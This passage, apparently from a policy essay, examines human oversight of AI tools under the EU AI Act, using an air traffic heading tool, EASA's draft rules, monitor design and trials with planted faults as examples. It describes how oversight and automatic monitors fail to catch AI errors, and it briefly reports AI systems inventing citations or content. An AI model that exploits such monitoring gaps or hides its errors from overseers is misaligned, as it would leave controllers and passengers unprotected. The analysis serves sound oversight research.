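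Franchina's scale is hard to apply to many of the systems Article 14 covers because they are both supervised and opaque. If the heading tool is a neural network and a controller approves its suggestions, the traditional tests apply because of the controller, but the adapted tests also apply because of the network. He doesn't say which tests should prevail. If supervision decides the matter, a company can avoid the adapted tests by assigning someone to watch a screen. The scale would work better if it measured whether the overseer had enough information, time and authority to prevent the harm.

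Franchina rejects strict liability but gives little argument against it. Strict liability can make a provider pay for harm that a customer's poor training helped cause, and it could discourage companies from offering useful safety tools. But a company can insure against the cost and spread it across its customers. Victims also don't have to identify a careless individual, which fits well with just culture.

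The EU has already chosen strict liability for manufacturers. Its revised directive also comes close to Franchina's idea, because it eases the burden of proof when a product is too complex for the victim to explain. That seems a better use of a sliding scale than adjusting the controller's fault, since opacity makes it harder for victims to prove their case and for controllers to detect errors.

Courts can keep the ordinary test of fault for claims against a controller personally, provided they apply it to what the controller could actually have done. In the earlier example of two converging aircraft, a careful controller needed 100 seconds to correct a bad heading but had only 90. The controller was therefore not at fault, though the air traffic service or the software company may have been at fault for creating that situation.

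## Fitting oversight rules into aviation

The requirements an air traffic tool must meet before it enters service largely determine whether a controller has enough time to make a correction. These requirements will come from aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules for the European Commission, is working out how to fit the AI Act's oversight duties into that law. It has published drafts but no final rules.

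### The route through Article 108

Article 108 of the AI Act amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety. When the Commission adopts detailed rules under that law on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15), which includes the duties on instructions and human oversight.

As adopted in 2024, Article 108 covers three areas: the airworthiness of aircraft, air traffic management and air navigation services, and unmanned aircraft. It leaves out pilot and controller licensing, airline operations and aerodromes. EASA intends to cover these as well. The terms of reference for its rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the rules on aircrew, aerodromes and controllers' licences among those to be amended.

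"Take into account" is a weaker instruction than "apply". It lets the Commission adapt a requirement that makes little sense in flight, such as halting a system that is flying the aircraft. It also makes it harder to challenge an aviation rule that is weaker than Article 14.

Article 108 does not carry over Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people and support them, because Article 26 is in Section 3 of the same chapter. Existing aviation rules already require much of what Article 26 does. Air traffic services have to train their controllers, check their competence and plan rosters that limit fatigue. But regulators wrote these rules for controllers who separate traffic themselves, and the rules don't limit how much traffic a controller may handle while also overseeing an AI tool.

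### Levels 0 to 3

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do and what they leave to the person. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. The finer divisions in the table follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper. The last column applies them to air traffic control.

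| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | Software that filters radar data |
| 1A | Sharpens what the person perceives | Makes every decision | A display that highlights converging aircraft |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision | The heading tool, when it only suggests |
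| 2A | Selects and carries out actions that serve the person's goal | Oversees and can override at any moment | The heading tool, when it sends headings unless blocked |
| 2B | Pursues a shared goal with the person, and both keep each other informed | Oversees and can override, but shares authority | A system that divides the traffic with the controller and adjusts the split as work builds up |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted | A system that runs a block of airspace while a controller elsewhere answers its alerts |
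| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing | The same system with no controller |

Level 1 corresponds to a person in the loop and Level 2 to a person on the loop. The version of the heading tool that sends headings by itself clearly belongs in Level 2. Placing it in 2A is a judgement, made because it does one fixed task and doesn't negotiate with the controller.

The definitions of the highest level vary slightly. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people can override a 3A system but not a 3B system. According to mefby, a 3B system has no person involved. A system that a person can watch but not override would therefore be 3B under Mitchell's definition but not under mefby's. Mitchell also says that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects 3B approvals in 2050. If so, the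 version of the heading tool that sends headings is about a decade away from regular use, although EASA has already drafted specifications for it.

A level describes the intended division of authority. If controllers accept each suggestion within a second, a tool approved at Level 1B operates much like one at Level 2, but without the safeguards Level 2 would bring. Companies have a reason to aim for the lower level, because EASA wants more evidence when a system has more authority or its failure could do more harm. One question EASA suggests authorities ask applicants addresses this problem: "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?"

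### The proposal of November 2025

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft "detailed specifications" on trustworthy AI for Levels 1 and 2. EASA presents it as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act and says it should keep safety at its current level. It is meant to serve the areas named in Article 108 first and other parts of aviation later.

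The draft doesn't cover every system at these two levels. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules, the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning while in use, and AI that checks other work without an independent human check. EASA confirms the general approach in the Halldale article, saying it is limiting the criticality of AI systems at first and does not allow learning during operations. Developers have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented process.

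That restriction helps with the problem of a tool that changes after training, because controllers would at least get a new version on a known date and the air traffic service could prepare them for it. It doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the new version separately near storms. That depends on another part of the draft, under which organisations define measurable performance indicators and look for deviations in service. If the only indicator is average accuracy, the new version of the heading tool that does better overall but worse near storms will still look like an improvement.

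Specification DS.AI.170 covers human-centred design. According to 120magl's summary, it requires the system to explain its operation to the user, help the user and the AI share a picture of the situation, allow tasks to move between them, and help manage errors. Article 14 of the AI Act contains no such set of design requirements. Franchina's complaint that the Act replaces a human-centred approach with oversight is therefore somewhat weaker in aviation, his own field, provided EASA keeps this part of the draft.

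EASA had worked out the details earlier, in the concept paper that serves as the basis for the rulemaking. The second issue of that paper, published in March 2024 and 283 pages long, has a chapter on human factors with sections on explanation, teamwork between people and AI, the style of the interface, errors and failures, as EASA's table of contents shows. Several of its objectives bear directly on oversight:

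- The user should be able to get an explanation, or more detail, on request. The developer also has to decide when an explanation should appear, considering how urgent the situation is.
- The system should tell the user about unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to correct them.
- Training and instructions should cover what to do when the system warns that it has left its operational domain or has low confidence in its output.

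The second objective comes closest to the time condition that Article 14 leaves out. Even a clear warning would fail this objective if it reached the controller too late to act on. The third objective connects a display to a procedure. For example, a procedure could require the controller to work out a new heading whenever the tool reports low confidence, so that the response depends less on the controller's impression at the time. This procedure would not address errors the tool makes with high confidence.

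EASA also distinguishes explanations for users from explanations for engineers. According to mefby, a pilot in flight needs the right information at the right time and level of detail, while certifiers and accident investigators need the deep technical view. The developers of the air traffic agents reached the same division of knowledge in a different way. This division makes the duty to "properly understand" a system more manageable for the person on shift.

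The proposal is not yet law. Detailed specifications are technical standards that EASA issues itself, and they get their legal force from the regulations that refer to them. A second proposal is meant to add those references, area by area. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned this second proposal for 2026. Comments on the first closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the first proposal as awaiting responses to the comments, with the second still to come. A company now designing an air traffic tool can read in some detail what EASA wants, but it can't be sure which parts will be in the final version.

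### The same tool at two levels

The proposal's main themes would lead to different designs for the two versions of the heading tool, as the table shows.

| | The tool suggests (Level 1B) | The tool sends unless blocked (Level 2A) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Helps the controller choose between the suggestion and another heading | Has to show within seconds whether there is a reason to object |
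| Alerting | Warns that the suggestion may be unreliable | Gives the same warning and holds the heading back until the controller approves it |
| Override | The controller ignores the suggestion | The controller needs a quick way to block a heading and another to cancel one already sent |
| Training | When to doubt a suggestion | Also how to monitor the tool and take traffic back from it |
| Failure of the tool | No suggestion appears, and the controller works by hand | The controller also needs to know which headings have reached a cockpit |

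The last row covers what the controller knows when the tool crashes. With a tool that only suggests instructions, the controller gave pilots every instruction they received and probably remembers the recent ones. But if the tool sends instructions itself, some aircraft may be following headings that the controller barely noticed. Stopping this tool safely therefore includes restoring the controller's picture of the traffic.

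EASA assesses both the level and the harm a failure could cause. According to 120magl, the draft has five hazard classes, from H1 for fatalities to H5 for no effect, and it expresses likelihood per hour of operation. "Extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours. The heading tool shows how much an overseer can help to reach such a figure.

Suppose the tool makes 200 suggestions in an eight-hour shift and 0.1% of them are wrong. That is 0.2 wrong headings a shift, or 0.025 an hour. A controller who catches 80% of them lets through 0.005 an hour, one in every 200 hours. If EASA demanded that a collision be extremely improbable, everything else in the system would have to stop all but one in five million of those missed headings:

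0.005 ÷ 0.000000001 = 5,000,000

Much of this protection already exists. Most bad headings don't point at another aircraft. When one does, the controller can still notice the conflict later, a separate alarm on the ground warns of aircraft getting too close, and the onboard system gives the pilots a last instruction. The overseer's first check improves the figure by a factor of five. This is a useful gain, but an engineer who needs a factor of 25 million, from 0.025 to one in a billion per hour, will look to other safeguards for most of it.

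Such a calculation also stops a company from citing the controller as the safeguard against every remaining fault. Engineers have to give the controller a success rate and justify it, and even 80% is optimistic for a tool that fails this rarely. The calculation could also determine whether the draft covers the tool. If the safety assessment finds that one wrong heading could lead straight to a collision, the tool may fall under the exclusion for catastrophic failures. If it finds several independent barriers in between, the draft probably covers the tool.

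EASA applies a related principle to AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, such as maintenance. A tool may not need its own qualification if staff fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such checks. A human check can thus replace some technical evidence, but only if it is full and independent. An engineer who glances at a list of suspected cracks and signs it has not met that standard.

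### Article 14's list in aviation terms

Each of the five abilities in paragraph 4 of Article 14 has a counterpart in EASA's documents and in what air traffic services already do.

| Ability under Article 14 | EASA's counterpart | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system and detect anomalies | A declared operational domain; information on limitations; monitoring in service | Training on local equipment before a controller works alone; further training when equipment changes; occurrence reports |
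| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Human factors requirements that deal with both too much and too little trust | Human factors lessons in refresher training |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Explanations suited to the user's task and the time available | Simulator sessions with the equipment |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | The user decides at Level 1 and can override at Level 2 | Controllers issue and change instructions on their own authority |
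| (e) Intervene or stop safely | Alerting, override and recovery; plans for failures | Contingency plans; practice of emergencies and equipment failures |

Aviation rules require more than the Act in several places. Under the Act, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products, but equipment that helps to separate aircraft needs an EASA certificate under 2023 rules for air traffic equipment. EASA is still learning how to run that regime, and its *NPA 2025-06* (2025) proposes updated guidance based on experience with the first approvals.

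The person overseeing the system must also be qualified. An air traffic controller needs a licence and must show competence again at least every three years to keep the endorsement for a particular unit. A hospital, by contrast, decides for itself whether a doctor is competent to oversee a diagnostic system. Controllers' refresher training must include unusual situations and emergencies, so an air traffic service could add failures of the heading tool to these sessions without creating a new kind of training.

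EASA's conference paper lists both over-trust and under-trust as challenges, whereas Laux and Ruschemeier found under-trust missing from Article 14. The paper also states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human role has to be "clear and workable".

But existing practice has one large gap, because examiners have no established way to check whether a controller would notice a bad heading from a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000. They check whether the controller can keep aircraft apart, so the licence shows the controller can take over, which is only part of what point (a) requires.

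### Kirwan's 165 requirements

EASA's specifications don't tell a design team what to show on the screen. Barry Kirwan, a human factors specialist at EUROCONTROL, tries to fill that gap in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. He points out that even ordinary automation in cockpits and towers needs extensive requirements and tests before people can work with it safely, and that AI will need more of both.

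His answer is a list of 165 detailed requirements in eight areas, including human-centred design, communication, teamwork, errors and failures, training, and the organisation's readiness for the system. The list came out of the same research project as the review of the tower assistant, in which a team worked through 160 questions.

Design teams applied the requirements to three prototypes. The first was meant to support a pilot startled by a sudden event, and the second to help a cockpit crew choose a new route or destination. The third was the tower assistant. The prototypes differed in maturity and in how much the AI did by itself. Kirwan concludes that the requirements work across such differences and that design teams accept them.

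This is encouraging because the method would otherwise look unmanageable. Teams can set aside requirements that don't fit their system and return to others when the design is further along. But the trial tested whether developers could use the list, not whether pilots and controllers catch more errors with the resulting designs. Even if a prototype met every applicable requirement on alerts, users could still miss an alert, as some participants missed the arrows in the tower display. The list is therefore more useful for working out what a careful developer should consider than for predicting what an overseer will be able to do.

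It does show what defining "effectively" in Article 14 would involve. To apply one sentence of the Act to an actual screen, a team has to answer well over a hundred questions. This may be a heavy burden for smaller companies, though the review of the tower assistant suggests that each analysis takes days rather than months.

### When nobody is watching

In June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA (2026) expects Level 3 systems to allow new kinds of operation in which the user is remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August. The paper is guidance in preparation for rules, and the November 2025 proposal doesn't cover Level 3.

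According to mefby, the paper introduces two forms of oversight for such operations. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the person watching. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

Remote oversight fits the wording of Article 14 fairly well, because a person can still intervene and the article doesn't require anyone to watch the system continuously. In practice, though, the person depends on the system to detect its own problems. A heading tool with a wrong wind reading may not issue an alert. When an alert does come, the remote controller hasn't been following the traffic and has to make sense of it in the time left. One controller might also be responsible for several blocks of airspace, and a storm front could set off alerts in all of them at once.

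Delegated oversight is much harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Software is not a natural person. EASA has some flexibility because aviation rules only have to take the requirement into account. It could argue that Article 14 is meant to reduce risk, and that an automatic monitor does this better than a person when events move too fast. That is true when a response is needed within a second or two, as Bainbridge had already concluded.

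How much such a monitor helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the tool's. Suppose the tool produces ten wrong headings in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90% of them. If the mistakes are independent, one wrong heading gets through on average. Now suppose that half of the wrong headings come from bad wind data, and the monitor uses the same data and catches none of those. It then misses all five of them and 10% of the other five, so an average of 5.5 get through. A certificate that stated only the 90% rate would leave out most of the remaining risk.

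Even a perfect monitor would not do everything a human overseer does, because it only compares the system's behaviour with limits that someone set beforehand. A controller can also decide that the limits are wrong for today, because a pilot sounds confused or a runway has just closed. At Level 3B, people can use their judgement only before the operation, when they set the limits, and afterwards, when they study the records and change them. This is a real form of control, and it may be enough for some operations, such as flying small drones over empty land. But calling it human oversight in the sense of Article 14 stretches the term, because no person oversees the system during the operation.

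### A support tool or something more

The pilots' associations would stop well before that point. In their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations say that AI should always support the people who operate a flight. It should present options, "never a fixed outcome", and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should choose an option or none, start any action, and be able to override any automation that uses an AI system's output.

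This would rule out Level 2, where the system acts unless someone stops it. In the Halldale article, ECA warns against rules that could be read as giving AI "operational authority, even limited" in safety-critical work. The heading tool would have to stay at Level 1, and even then, suggesting a single heading might be too close to a fixed outcome. Two or three alternatives would make the controller think about the choice, but would take longer to read. The demand for confidence levels has less support from experiments, since accurate confidence labels made it harder to reject an aid's mistakes when they were labelled with the highest confidence.

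The associations' strongest argument is that as long as pilots, controllers and maintenance staff answer for the results of decisions made with AI, they need a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. The associations also fear that sharing decisions with an AI system would blur liability and tempt people to shift blame rather than do what is safest. A controller might act defensively in this way if investigators looked only at whether the tool had been right.

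They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a system showed a person at any moment. Such a record could clear a controller whose screen showed a plausible heading and no warning, or incriminate one who had four seconds of warning and missed it. This helps explain why they insist in the same paper that nobody use operational data for criminal or administrative proceedings against individuals.

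The associations and EASA disagree about what counts as sufficient evidence for opaque systems. The associations consider "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or trace unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance, a standard that would exclude most neural networks from these uses. EASA accepts, in mefby's summary, that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. It wants developers to define the operational domain precisely, show that the training data represent it, and test how the system performs inside it. This approach would admit some neural networks based on evidence about their behaviour, but it only works if somebody notices when the system leaves its domain. The associations doubt that this will happen, warning that an AI system at the edge of its domain may stop answering or make up a solution without telling the user.

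The air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA has long taken a similar view of automation in general, arguing that controllers should remain active rather than passive users of a system. All these bodies have an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers, but research on monitoring independently supports their argument.

Aviation staff as a whole seem less opposed than their associations, but not enthusiastic. EASA asked professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, and Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* reports an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7. Two thirds of respondents rejected at least one. According to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, EASA has been preparing a similar survey of the public for 2026, with scenarios that include aircraft taxiing by themselves. The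 answers won't determine whether any system is approved.

Supporters of more automation also cite safety. EASA writes that AI can improve air traffic management and "enhance safety in ways that were previously unimaginable". Its conference paper specifies that some applications reduce existing risks or allow improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. European research funders want AI to help air traffic management reach higher levels of automation. CORDIS's *Industrial Research & Validation for Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a call for projects, mentions support for complex operations and the safe integration of new kinds of aircraft, such as drones and supersonic jets. On this view, without more automation, controllers would have to do a harder job with the same human limits.

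Proposed Issue 03 turns the argument into a possible rule, which mefby calls "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents it prevents. EASA proposes that a system shown to make operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would decide, the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no system could go below a fixed minimum.

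Suppose controllers overlook ten conflicts in every 100,000 without the heading tool and four with it, including two that the tool created. An assessment of failures alone counts the two new conflicts, while an assessment of the net benefit counts six fewer overlooked conflicts overall. Passengers have good reason to prefer the second count. But the figure of four holds only if controllers go on noticing conflicts as well as they did in the trial. If they lose practice and after some years overlook seven more, the total rises to eleven. The tool will then have made the airspace less safe, and EASA will have accepted less evidence for it because of a benefit that no longer exists.

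## Testing whether oversight works

A tool's safety benefit can depend on how well controllers keep noticing conflicts, which can only be known by measuring it. The same problem arises for every high-risk system, because Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee it. To prove that they can, a provider has to know what counts as effective and how to test for it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

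Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. A person can fail by lacking just one of them:

- Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A controller who spots a bad heading and presses "cancel" lacks only this if the button is broken.
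- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what to do and when. An alert and willing controller with a working button lacks only this if the tool has used a wrong wind reading and nothing on the screen shows it.
- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. A controller who sees the danger, knows the remedy and freezes lacks only this.
- Fitting intentions mean wanting to reduce risks while giving other interests their due. A controller who lets a bad heading through to discredit the tool lacks only this.

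An overseer who stops meeting one condition often stops meeting another. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The overseer first loses self-control and soon no longer knows what the vehicles are doing.

Sterz and colleagues say that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, but they warn against adopting this definition directly in law. The definition is still awkward for companies, because a test that shows controllers lacked the information or time to catch a fault also shows that they weren't to blame for missing it.

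Most of Article 14's list fits these conditions. Being able to override and stop a system concerns causal power and self-control, while understanding the system and interpreting its output concern epistemic access. Almost nothing in the list corresponds to fitting intentions. The list also leaves out the system's input, although a controller who can't see which wind reading the tool used will struggle to judge the heading it gives.

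Working conditions can help or hinder oversight, and some do both. People who must explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but they may stop overriding the system if they have to file a report each time. People in badly designed jobs may override good outputs just to feel needed.

The four conditions are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for setting a pass mark. On this account, overseers know enough if they know enough to achieve their objectives, so an examiner can test their knowledge only by watching whether they succeed. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how effective oversight must be for a given job.

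### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance. One is a checklist. An auditor might ask whether anyone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

A checklist takes little effort to apply, and an auditor can repeat it after every update. It can also identify some clear failures, such as a system that gives people no means of intervening. But it can't show that anyone catches faults. In the earlier example of two converging aircraft, the controller could have had the training, the authority and a button to intervene, and still have been ten seconds too late.

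The other way to test oversight is to measure overseers' performance. Overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a heading. These studies need people trained to run them, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled whether a company should repeat them after each update or change of staff.

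Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. That would miss the most dangerous case, where oversight clearly passes the checklist but still fails. It would be safer to base the requirement for experiments on how much harm a missed fault could do.

Neither method has an agreed threshold. The standards that might set one are unfinished and won't be easy to complete. A detection rate good enough for sorting job applications could be dangerously low for air traffic control. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so researchers can't count unfair outputs until someone chooses a definition. Without testable standards, Langer and colleagues warn, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and companies can defend whatever they did as the best possible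 option.

Air traffic control has an easier time with some of this. Two aircraft either keep the required distance or they don't.

### A trial with planted faults

Suppose an air traffic service wants to test the version of the heading tool that only suggests headings. Licensed controllers handle ordinary traffic in a simulator, and the test team replaces a few of the tool's suggestions with wrong ones. Some would send an aircraft towards another, and others are based on a wrong wind reading or an outdated position. The controllers know that the tool can be wrong, but they don't know when it will be.

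The team should score faults visible on the radar screen separately from those that require a second data source to find. If every controller misses the wrong wind reading, the display probably needs changing more than the controllers do.

Aviation already has simulators, and hospitals are beginning to see the need for something similar. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for testing AI tools for patient messages in an isolated environment, where mistakes can't reach patients. People who know they are in a simulator are probably more alert than they are during ordinary work, so the results will tend to make oversight look more effective than it is.

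The trial needs to measure at least the share of faulty suggestions that controllers reject, the share of sound suggestions they reject, and how long they take to give a better instruction after a suggestion appears. A planted fault counts as caught only if the controller acts before the aircraft come too close. The slowest response times matter more than the average.

A fourth measure could show whether controllers check at all. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted single wrong figures in financial briefs and counted how often the reviewer looked up the original statements. The reviewer was an AI model, so the results don't directly measure how people behave, but the method would also work with people. If a controller accepts ten headings without opening the wind display, the test team can see that the controller didn't check the wind, even if all ten headings were sound.

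In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted social science with 280 runs, the scoring credited researchers with containing a failure if they detected a design flaw and refused to approve the result. A scheme that rewarded only finished papers would have counted the refusal against them. Three experts judged all the outputs without knowing which arrangement had produced them. An air traffic trial should likewise credit a controller who stops using the tool for good reason, and ask a panel that doesn't know the test conditions to judge doubtful cases.

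The trial also needs to compare one group of controllers working without the tool, another group working with it, and a set of runs in which the simulator carries out every suggestion unchecked. The table shows possible results per 10,000 headings. It assumes that controllers choose a wrong heading 0.5% of the time when working by hand, that the tool is wrong 0.1% of the time, and that controllers using it reject 2% of its sound suggestions.

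| Arrangement | Wrong headings |
|---|---|
| Controller alone | 50 |
| Tool alone | 10 |
| Both, controller catches 80% of the tool's faults | about 3 |
| Both, controller catches 40% | about 7 |
| Both, controller catches none | about 11 |

A controller who catches 80% of the ten faults still leaves three wrong headings. Two are faults they missed, and the third is their own, because they replace the 208 suggestions they reject with headings that are wrong 0.5% of the time. A controller who catches none of the faults makes the results slightly worse, with 11 errors instead of ten. Without the run in which nobody checks the tool, the air traffic service would see only that errors fell from 50 to 11 and might credit the overseer with the improvement.

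### How many faults?

Suppose the service wants controllers to catch 80% of faults and regards 60% as unacceptable. A handful of planted faults won't separate the two, because a weak group can have a lucky day. The service has to limit two mistakes: passing a group that really catches 60%, and failing a group that really catches 80%. A standard formula gives the number of faults required:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6))² ≈ 42

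The square roots measure how much results vary by chance at each rate. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of passing the weak group to about 2.5%, and 0.84 gives the good group about an 80% chance of passing. With 42 faults, the pass mark would be 32, which a group that really catches 60% would reach about 2% of the time.

The good group would still fail the test one time in five, which may be too often for a provider that has spent years on a tool. To raise the group's chance of passing to 90%, the test would need about 55 faults. Comparing two displays, each used by its own group of controllers, would take roughly 80 faults per display because chance affects both results.

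Smaller differences take much more testing to detect. The last column is based on the more reliable tool from the earlier examples, which gives a controller one wrong suggestion every five shifts.

| To tell 80% from | Planted faults | Shifts at a realistic fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 70% | about 150 | about 750 |
| 75% | about 560 | about 2,800 |

Even the shortest of these tests takes 1,680 hours in the simulator if a shift lasts eight hours. The formula also assumes the results for different faults are independent, but one controller's results tend to resemble each other. If the 42 faults were split between only two controllers, the trial would mostly measure those two people's performance.

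Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of faults by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of faults per controller and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between controllers. With six faults per controller and a ρ of 0.2, the requirement doubles to 84 faults, spread across 14 controllers. Giving 42 controllers about one fault each avoids the correction, but controllers may not grow as complacent in five shifts as they would in a year.

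Planting faults in 10% of suggestions would give each controller 20 per shift and shorten the trial to days. But a trial with so many faults would overstate how well controllers catch them in normal work, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones, as the experiment with cluttered images showed.

A trial with frequent faults can still rule out poor designs early. A display that fails when faults are common is unlikely to do better when they are rare, so the service can reject it after a few shifts and run the long trial only on designs that pass.

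### Why live service is slow

A service that uses the tool could wait for real faults instead of using the simulator. If controllers work ten shifts a day with the tool, it will make 42 wrong suggestions in about three weeks. These would be hard to recognise because a log shows which suggestions the controllers accepted, but not which of those were wrong. Somebody would have to recheck about 42,000 suggestions by independent means.

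Collecting enough serious faults takes far longer. If one wrong suggestion in a hundred would bring two aircraft too close, the service needs 4,200 wrong suggestions to collect 42 serious ones. At ten shifts a day, that takes almost six years. By then the provider will have updated the tool several times, so the early results will come from versions no longer in use.

Planting faults in live work would speed this up. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A screener who misses one is notified, and no harm results. Air traffic control is riskier because a controller who accepts a planted heading may start reading it to the pilot before the software can withdraw it. The method could work only where the software holds the instruction long enough to prevent this, and few controllers would want deliberate errors added during a storm.

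### What recent evaluations have measured

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most oversight research is disconnected from practice, consisting of either conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Some recent studies come closer to a trial with planted faults, but few measure everything such a trial would.

The best match comes from a medical experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors dealt with the errors inadequately, which implies a detection rate of roughly 25% to 35%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not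 Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements.

The sample is small, but the doctors together had 80 chances to catch an error, enough to make a true detection rate as high as 60% very unlikely. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the rarity of errors doesn't explain why the doctors missed them. They did the task in a simulation, with no patients waiting.

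Pilots in working hospitals have tended not to test whether clinicians catch errors in AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. Researchers commonly measured the length of the messages and how much the text changed. Neither measure shows whether oversight worked, because a doctor can make the greeting friendlier and still leave a wrong dose in place.

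*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) shows that researchers can measure accuracy and time together. Default judgments are rulings against people who never responded to a claim, and reviewers must check that the claimant's papers meet the requirements. With an AI assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time per requirement. They also appeared to raise fewer false objections without overlooking more real problems. But the AI helped them check court papers, which is a different task from checking the AI.

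Other evaluations have to assume how good the overseers are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on American food aid, assuming that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. If they correct only 60%, reviewing only flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. The number is the same when the AI's detection rate drops from 80% to 60%. In this model, the reviewers' skill matters about as much as the AI's, so it deserves the same testing.

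*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points to another thing worth testing, which is how a system chooses which outputs reach a reviewer. Its experiment did not observe reviewers' decisions. If the heading tool asked for approval only when its confidence was low, a controller could catch every fault on the screen but never see the worst ones, because the tool had been confident in those outputs.

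Publicized failures are a poor way to measure how well oversight works. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed that cases cited in a filing did not exist. The court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later vacated. The lawsuit shows that qualified people can miss such errors, but nobody knows how many invented cases other lawyers caught and deleted. The same paper cites AI summaries of clinical records with invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, so a clinician could read dozens of summaries without seeing any invented content.

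### Green's case against oversight policies

If oversight so often goes untested, a law that relies on it may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight functions the policies give them. He argues that by assuming people can, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms and give officials and the public a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, blame shifts from the agency that chose the system and the vendor that sold it to the front-line worker.

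Time pressure is part of the explanation. Speaking about the algorithms behind Gmail, Green said that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. If no such evidence exists, the agency should run experiments that test people and the algorithm together. The public then reviews the justification through a democratic process. The agency may adopt the system only after approval, and monitoring continues afterwards. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas under most oversight policies critics have to wait for a failure.

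A doctor who catches a third of the errors in AI drafts is a poor safeguard but still prevents some harm, so it is too sweeping to claim that people can't oversee AI. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did identify an automated system's errors, and warn against dismissing oversight altogether. Green's proposal still holds, because it requires only that agencies stop claiming protection they haven't demonstrated.

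Some evidence also suggests that human oversight can create a false sense of security. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. An overseer who never catches an error could raise trust as much as an effective one.

### Institutionalised distrust

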